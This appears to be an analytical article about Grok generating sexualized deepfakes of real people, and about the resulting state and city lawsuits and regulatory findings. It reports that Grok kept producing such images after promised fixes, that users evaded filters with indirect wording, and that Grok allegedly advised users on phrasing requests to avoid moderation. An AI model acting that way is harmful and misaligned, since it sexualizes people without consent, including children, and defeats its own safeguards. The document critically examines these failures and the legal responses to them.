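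Even for nudity, applying the rule requires deciding whether the person shown is imaginary and whether they are an adult, which is difficult for three kinds of picture.

Suppose Grok generates a topless woman whom nobody named in the request but whom any fan would recognize as a famous singer. Treating her as imaginary would defeat the purpose of the rule, because the singer suffers much the same harm either way. xAI could compare finished images with the faces of famous people and block close matches. Too low a threshold would block many invented women who happen to look a little like an actress, while too high a threshold would let an image through after a small change to the nose. The method doesn't work for people who aren't famous, such as a schoolteacher, because xAI has no reference pictures of them.

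A user might upload a photo of a neighbor and ask for a fictional character based on her. If xAI judges whether a person is "imaginary" by the finished picture, the picture may pass once the face has changed enough. If it judges by the source, the picture fails because a real woman's photo went into it. A rule based on the source is safer and easier to apply, since xAI has a record of what the user uploaded. xAI had a similar restriction in August 2025, when it withheld the spicy option from uploaded photos. To work, the rule would have to cover every later edit of the picture. It would also stop adults from making such images of themselves, but that seems a small loss compared with the protection it gives everyone else.

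A 25-year-old actor can legally play a teenager because a film producer can check the actor's birth certificate, but a generated character who looks young has no real age to check. If the user says the character is 25 and the picture looks like a girl of 14, the picture is the only evidence that matters to viewers. The sensible policy is to go by appearance and refuse when in doubt, as OpenAI did when it blocked edits to photos that appeared to show children.

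Musk did not explain how Grok should treat any of these cases. He said on January 14 that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. The Internet Watch Foundation's findings suggest that such images existed.

### Tests made after the restrictions

On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that people could still use Grok on X to undress people in photos despite the ban on edits, and TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that the ban was easy to get around. These reports came within a day of the announcement, so the company may still have been rolling out the change.

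The gap between X and the separate app lasted longer. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported on January 16 that the app was still generating explicit images. In the Reuters tests of mid- and late January, the chatbot still carried out most of the reporters' requests. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, a reprint of the Reuters article, adds that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many. xAI had evidently concentrated on the account, where everyone could see the images. *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), from the computer security company Malwarebytes, concluded that the core pattern of abuse remained. That conclusion is right about the chatbot but too pessimistic about the public account.

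Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) also found that Grok would still undress men, though X had promised to protect "real people". If the software protected women better, xAI may have built its checks around the cases in the news. Six of the nine Reuters reporters were men, so their results might overstate how often Grok would have undressed a woman at that time. Engadget called the safeguards "flimsy" because they stopped the more obvious requests but missed others.

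In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualized images and videos made with Grok Imagine, some stylized and others photorealistic, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site. They showed celebrities, as well as Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ashley St. Clair, who had sued xAI over such images in January. Users had learned to describe what they wanted indirectly. After WIRED asked about the material, some of it became unavailable, and X removed some posts for breaking its rules.

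A few dozen items aren't enough to show how often Grok made such images in June, especially since the reporters were looking for them. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) is also about hosting, and a company can host old pictures that its current software would not make. But even old pictures count against xAI, because X had promised in January to remove posts with nonconsensual nudity, and in several cases it acted only after a journalist found them. The Canadian privacy commissioner, who published his findings that month, said he had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

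Investigators in the Virginia attorney general's office made the most recent checks shortly before the state sued on November 23. They found that Grok moderated images inconsistently and would advise users on how to word requests to avoid moderation, according to Claims Journal's account of the complaint. No court has tested the allegation, and Virginia, as the plaintiff, had an incentive to look for failures. The advice may not always have worked, but giving it is still a failure because a properly trained model would refuse.

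WIRED's and Virginia's findings point to the same weakness. If indirect wording can produce a sexual image that Grok would otherwise refuse to make, xAI is relying heavily on checks of the request. Either its check of the finished image misses a lot, or xAI has set that check to allow more than its written rules do.

On the day of the lawsuits, X's safety team said that users had worked "aggressively" to get around the safeguards and that the company had "acted promptly" to tighten them. In *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes the team as saying the protections are "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people", but objects that the company took weeks to get the situation under control. xAI had refused similar requests in May 2025, but the refusals did not last. The Reuters reporters did not have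 to work aggressively to get around the safeguards in January, and they told Grok outright that nobody had consented.

The November promise from X's safety team covered only "explicit" content, which usually doesn't include bikini pictures. It was therefore narrower than xAI's August 2026 policy, which bans undressing real people.

### Spicy mode and adult content in late 2026

The November lawsuits are the best evidence that spicy mode still exists. Virginia and Oregon accuse the company of promoting it and describe it in the present tense, as a mode that turns a photograph of a person into a sexual or nude image or video. But a complaint can describe a product as it was when the alleged violations happened, so this doesn't prove that a new subscriber in December 2026 would find a "Spicy" button. The description also doesn't match the first version, which in mid-August 2025 didn't offer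 the spicy option for uploaded photos. In June, InternetUA referred to Grok's spicy modes in the past tense.

There is better evidence that sexual content itself remains, whatever xAI calls the setting. IBTimes UK reported in June 2026 that xAI's terms still allowed for "sexual situations". That same month, two recent employees estimated that most of Grok's traffic was sexual. For Grok Imagine 1.0 and later versions, the August policy's main restrictions, on paper, are on sexual images of real people and children. It still allows sexual images of invented adults, as does Musk's R-rated rule.

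Some customers thought xAI had restricted too much. Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok that consumers had sent to the FTC, and took the title *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* from one of them. A customer also reported that a bank had refunded the full amount because there had been "a mass cancellation", though this is weak evidence of how many others canceled. But the complaints suggest that some people had paid for an uncensored product and believed they were no longer getting one.

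### How xAI markets Grok now

xAI still presents Grok as less restricted when the subject is politics. On April 9, 2026, it sued to stop a Colorado law on AI and discrimination, telling the court that it had developed Grok to answer "without regard to political correctness", according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). A court filing is a legal argument and not an advertisement, but this one closely resembles what Musk was telling customers in 2023. His public praise of Grok 4.20 in 2026 used the same vocabulary.

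xAI now emphasizes its limits on pictures of real people. In November, X's safety team called protecting children "non-negotiable" and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. The company has also sued at least two people in the United States, the first in July, accusing them of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material.

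## The legal claim that weak safeguards were a selling point

On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and xAI over sexualized images made with Grok. Jay Jones of Virginia told the court that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". Jones can easily show that xAI advertised sexual content, because Musk did so in public. He also has to show that the company misled people about how well it protected them.

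Jones and Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, are both Democrats. In November they filed coordinated cases in their own states' courts, with help from the law firm of Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's former attorney general. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first suits by American states over the images. New Mexico followed in December. SpaceX had warned investors in October that Virginia was considering a suit. The Virginia and Oregon cases were unresolved when Popular AI reviewed them on December 2.

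### Virginia's argument, step by step

Jones argues that Musk decided to make Grok stand out through sexual content because it was behind its competitors, and that the company then removed safeguards, assured the public that Grok and X were safe, and harmed people on a very large scale. Rankin notes that Jones and Rayfield took much of their evidence from journalists' investigations. They will therefore probably need documents and testimony from inside the company to prove the parts that rest on anonymous sources.

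Jones calls Grok a "lagging product" that the company wanted to push to tens of millions of new users. In Oregon's case, Rayfield cites SpaceX filings that put the combined monthly users of Grok and X at about 550 million in the year to March 2026, of whom about 117 million had used Grok's AI features (Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Rayfield uses these figures to argue that harmful images could reach a huge audience. They also support Jones's claim that Grok was lagging, since only about one user in five had tried its features even though X put them in front of everyone.

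Jones alleges that Musk led the decision to sell sexual content and that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits", as quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Jones relies partly on the 2023 announcement, which used the phrases "rebellious streak" and "spicy questions". According to The Record, he treats "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives knew Grok could produce child sexual abuse material. The inference is poor because Grok could not make pictures in 2023 and the announcement did not mention sex. Spicy mode and Musk's remark about VHS are far better evidence of a commercial plan, though a plan to sell sexual content need not include content depicting real people.

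Jones accuses xAI both of having "stripped out" safeguards that were standard in the industry and of having "declined to implement" them. The first accusation requires proof that the safeguards once existed. Former employees have described one such removal, when xAI stopped telling staff to skip sexual material in training. To support the second, he compares xAI with its rivals, most of which he says designed their products so that they could not make sexualized images. That overstates the rivals' success, since some users got bikini edits from ChatGPT and Gemini.

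Jones also quotes xAI's published instructions for Grok, in which the company told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. The instructions are stronger evidence than any slogan because someone at xAI chose the wording. People call grown women girls, but five of the seven teenage years come before 18, so a cautious company would have told Grok to treat "teenage" as a warning. However, the instructions guided the chatbot, and xAI could still have applied a stricter check to the finished picture.

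Rayfield alleges more specifically that xAI did not adequately test Grok before release by having people try to make it fail, did not adequately filter requests and results, did not use independent evaluators, and did not track how users got around its limits. Reporters saw Grok Imagine blur some results in August 2025, so xAI had at least one filter, and the court would have to decide how good a filter needed to be to count as adequate.

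The public assurances are easier to document. X promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and xAI's policy banned pornographic likenesses. In January 2026, X announced it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Jones calls the January statements "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because users could still make such images in the separate app and on the website. The announcement may have been literally accurate, since it concerned the account on X. But consumer protection law generally also covers accurate statements that leave a false impression, and many readers would have assumed the fix applied to Grok everywhere.

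Both attorneys general cite the estimate of three million sexualized images as evidence of harm, the last step in the argument. They also said that millions of people were victims, but the estimate can't establish that because it counted images, not people, and included images of invented people.

Rayfield also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X Corp. to the national tip line, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88 percent. The increase fits Rayfield's account, but it does not measure how much abuse material Grok made. xAI had told Congress that it submitted about 127,000 reports in the first 16 weeks of 2026, so at least 93,000 of the January reports must have come from X Corp., which also reports files that users upload. Some of the January reports may also have been old ones that xAI sent again with more detail.

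### What each state has to prove

Virginia's case is about what the companies told people. Jones alleges that they misrepresented what safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and that they intentionally concealed risks. Most of the case would fail if a court found that the companies had described the product accurately, even if its safeguards were weak.

Rayfield makes a similar claim but adds two others. One is that the companies knew of significant defects and did not disclose them when people received the product. This disclosure rule is harder to apply to Grok than to a used car because xAI constantly changes the software. Rayfield may therefore have to show what was wrong, and what the company knew, on the date a particular person began using Grok.

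Rayfield's other claim is that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unconscionable practice, which roughly means one too unfair for the law to tolerate. In principle, he could win on it even if every public statement about Grok was true. This claim is the closest either state comes to suing over Grok's design.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Oregon Unlawful Trade Practices Act |
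| Misleading assurances | Yes | Yes |
| Other claims | Intentional concealment of risks | Undisclosed defects; unconscionable practice |
| Maximum penalty per willful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies | Court order, restitution to consumers, return of gains | Permanent court order, return of gains |

The maximum total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026) quotes Jones as seeking justice for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X". If a court counted one violation for each of two million account holders, the maximum in Virginia would be $5 billion. If it instead found 40 misleading statements and counted each once, the maximum would be $100,000.

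According to Popular AI, Oregon has asked the court to count each misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately. Forty violations would bring at most $1 million in penalties, which SpaceX could easily pay. SpaceX said in August that it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). That sum also covers privacy and patent disputes, so it is not an estimate of the cost of the Grok images alone.

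A court order could therefore matter more than the penalties. A judge might forbid the company to make false statements about safety, and the company could comply by saying less. An order that required Grok to refuse sexual edits of real people's photos, in the app as well as on X, would do much more. Oregon's claim about unfair design gives a judge a clearer reason to require this than Virginia's claims do.

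### Whether "spicy" marketing helps or hurts a deception claim

Jones and Rayfield say that xAI both promoted its lack of safeguards and deceived people about it. xAI could reply that nobody can be deceived about something a company advertises openly. Musk promoted the spicy setting by name, and The Verge published its report on the topless videos of Taylor Swift two days after he announced Grok Imagine.

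This reply would be convincing against a subscriber who tapped "Spicy" and complained about seeing nudity, but much less so against a woman who posted a holiday photo on X and had never opened Grok Imagine. She had no reason to study the settings of a video generator, and X's rules prohibited intimate images made without consent. Even someone who knew the slogan had learned only that Grok would produce sexual content, not that its safeguards were weak.

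The reply also gets stronger with time. By the second week of January 2026, the undressing of women on X was international news, and it would be hard to argue that the company was still concealing the risk. The deception claims therefore look strongest for the period before late December, when most X users would not have known what Grok could do to their photos, and for the period starting January 14, when the company said it had fixed the problem on X.

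The marketing is more useful for proving intent. The states can collect their maximum penalties only for willful violations, and a company that names a setting "Spicy" can hardly claim that the sexual results were an accident. But Musk has said that Grok should show nudity only of imaginary adults, and xAI can argue that this is what it was selling. To rebut that, the states need more than the slogan. They need evidence about real people, such as the safety staff's reported warnings and the videos of Swift.

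The marketing probably helps Oregon more than Virginia. Rayfield can use it to show that the company knowingly offered an unfair product. Jones can use it to show a motive for deception, but he also has to explain why the public should not have believed the company when it called the product spicy.

### The attorneys general's letter and California's investigation

Officials described spicy mode as a design choice long before November. In their January letter to xAI, the 35 attorneys general called some of Grok's behavior "a feature, not a bug" and gave spicy mode as an example, according to Kelley Drye. They acknowledged that "bad actors" among the users were also involved.

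Rayfield and Jones both signed that letter and used a version of its phrase when they sued, but with a different meaning. The feature in the January letter was explicit content, which xAI would be unlikely to deny offering, but when they sued in November it was the lack of safeguards, which xAI denies.

According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, the officials who signed the letter asked xAI to remove the images Grok had already made, act against users who had created illegal content, and let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their posts. The last request would have protected people whether or not a bikini counts as nudity. Officials from Utah, Kansas and Idaho signed, as did officials from New York and Washington, so concern about Grok was not limited to Democratic states. The letter also makes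 it hard for xAI to claim it did not know about the problem after January.

California did not sign. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already announced an investigation of xAI over similar conduct.

### Baltimore's suit and the women's class action

On March 24, eight months before the two states sued, Baltimore filed a case under the city's consumer protection ordinance. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) treats deception and unfairness as separate violations, much as Oregon later did. The city argues that the practice is unfair because people cannot reasonably avoid the harm: Grok can make a sexual image of someone who has never used it and does not know that anyone has requested one.

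The company relies on its own rules, which ban nonconsensual images. Such a ban is normally an instruction to users, and one user's violation doesn't make the policy deceptive. Baltimore's lawyers respond that the companies themselves broke the rules, because their software made the images and their account posted them. They argue that X was telling the public it did not allow such images while its own chatbot was publishing them.

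They also quote Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, from her written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2024. She promised zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, including in computer-generated images, and described a ban on putting someone's face on another person's nude body. Grok could not generate images for another seven months, so she was not misdescribing it. But X had told Congress that it understood this kind of abuse, which undermines any suggestion that the events of late 2025 surprised the company.

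In the complaint, Baltimore's lawyers quote a web page that they attribute to the companies. According to the page, spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people" and sexual deepfakes are "strictly prohibited". This would be very damaging if xAI had written it, but the page appeared on a site that uses the name Grok Imagine and has an address outside xAI's usual ones. A business with that name, separate from xAI, had announced "Spicy Mode" in a press release the previous October. Unless Baltimore can show that the companies ran or approved the page, it loses its most direct example of a false promise about the setting.

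Some of the other evidence is also weak. Baltimore's lawyers cite SpeechMap's ranking of Grok as the most permissive model, but SpeechMap tests written answers on contentious subjects, not pictures. They argue that the slogan "maximal truth seeking" implies strong safeguards, but few customers would read it that way. They also write that Grok sexualized three million images in the 11 days after Musk shared his bikini picture, but the researchers' count began two days before he shared it. This error overstates the post's role in the surge.

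The city has a better argument about the post itself. Its lawyers call it marketing because Musk ran both companies and was showing millions of followers that Grok would put a real person in a bikini. Unlike the spicy setting, the post promoted the same kind of edit that X users were making of women. But Musk had consented to his own picture, and joking about it is not the same as inviting people to do it to strangers. Many people did so anyway, and the company left the feature on.

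Women have also sued directly. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a California federal court on January 23, mentions the "spicy" mode as background and alleges that xAI went "one step further" in December by letting users have Grok alter other people's photos on X. One plaintiff posted a photo on January 1, and Grok made and published at least six altered versions, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. xAI asked the court to pause the case and move it to Texas, but a judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Those rulings do not decide whether the women's claims are valid.

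### What regulators have found

The Canadian privacy commissioner, unlike the American officials, has finished an investigation. His June 2026 findings on safeguards and consent deserve more weight than the allegations in a complaint, although the companies reject the findings and American courts do not have to follow them.

The findings support Jones and Rayfield's claim that the safeguards were weak, but the commissioner did not need to decide whether that weakness was a selling point. Under Canadian privacy law, using someone's photo without valid consent is a violation whether the company did it to attract customers or out of carelessness. That makes the Canadian case easier to prove than the American ones, since nobody has to establish what Musk wanted.

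The European Union opened its own investigation in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Opening an investigation does not establish that the company broke the law.

### The company's defense

X's safety team responded the day the two states sued, in a statement that Silverman quotes at length. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", even when AI generates it, and said the company also forbids explicit images of real people who have not consented. The team said users who made such material with Grok Imagine had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked hard to get around the safeguards. It added that when some succeeded "earlier this year", the company promptly tightened its protections, and that it keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics.

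The team also said that software screens every request before Grok generates an image and checks every result afterward. If someone tries to break the safeguards, the company's responses include acting against the account and notifying law enforcement. The company wants offenders prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

This defense is partly right, because someone who asks for a sexual picture of a child is responsible for that request, and no filter catches everything. But the phrase "earlier this year" is misleading. Grok was already altering images of women on X to undress them in May 2025, and the surge began in December.

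The team's claim that software checks every request and every result could become a problem for the company. The claim is in the present tense, and the team did not say when the checks began. If they were not in place during the surge, Rayfield is right that Grok lacked a basic safeguard. If they were, they let through a very large number of sexualized pictures, including some that appeared to show children, and internal records should show why.

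xAI did send reports to law enforcement, but many were of little use at first. Rayfield says that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI submitted in 2025, because the rest lacked necessary information. Harrison Dupré overstates the problem by calling more than 90 percent of them "completely useless", since xAI later resubmitted many with more detail. But the number of reports doesn't prove that xAI was protecting children, because investigators initially couldn't act on nine out of ten of them.

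xAI has also taken users to court. Its July 2026 suit against a person accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok was the first of its kind, according to Harrison Dupré, who sees the company as trying to put the blame on users. The suit can serve that purpose and still be justified, because the accused person may well have done it. A user's guilt also does not settle whether the company sold a badly designed product. Both can be responsible for the same picture.

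The company's suit against Ashley St. Clair was very different because she was complaining about abuse, not accused of it. St. Clair alleges that Grok kept making sexual images of her after she told it that she did not consent, and that it undressed her in photos taken when she was 14. She argues that Grok is a defective product. According to KTVZ, an Oregon television station, xAI responded by suing her in Texas for $75,000, arguing that she had accepted terms of service that require users to bring disputes in Tarrant County. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said she had never heard of a defendant doing this.

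This tactic should be of little use against Virginia and Oregon, because an attorney general enforcing state law has not agreed to xAI's terms the way a user who opens an account may have.

### Whether immunity for user content covers Grok

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from liability for publishing material that somebody else created. X has already benefited from it in a case over pornography that a user had posted. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes the ruling, in which the court described the immunity as broad and read an exception for intellectual property narrowly.

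In that case, X was hosting somebody else's material. When Grok alters a photo, a user supplies the request and perhaps the photo, but xAI's model produces the new picture. The company could argue that Grok is a tool, like photo-editing software, and that the user is the real author. Baltimore's lawyers anticipated this argument in their complaint, writing that Grok "functions as the creator" of the images, since a short request leaves most of the choices to the model.

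The city's argument is strongest for spicy mode, because more of the sexual content comes from xAI's software. A person who taps "Spicy" has not specified whether the woman will wink or undress, whereas a person who types "put her in a bikini" has specified the sexual change. If a court divides responsibility this way, xAI might have a better defense for the bikini pictures on X than for the spicy mode videos, which fewer people saw.

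The states might also get around Section 230 immunity by suing over the company's own promises instead of the pictures, but this does not always work. A federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while it offered fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Other people had made those apps, whereas xAI made Grok, but the ruling still gives xAI a reason to argue that a claim about false assurances is really a claim about users' content.

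Since August 1, 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let people generate nonconsensual sexualized images, and the companies behind them can face fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Under a law like this, the state only has to show what the tool lets people do, without having to prove that anyone lied or that weak safeguards were part of a business plan.

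xAI went to court to stop the law, and the Trump administration's Justice Department took its side. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)). The ban took effect almost seven months after the wave of images on X, so Virginia and Oregon still have to rely on general consumer law for what Grok did that winter.
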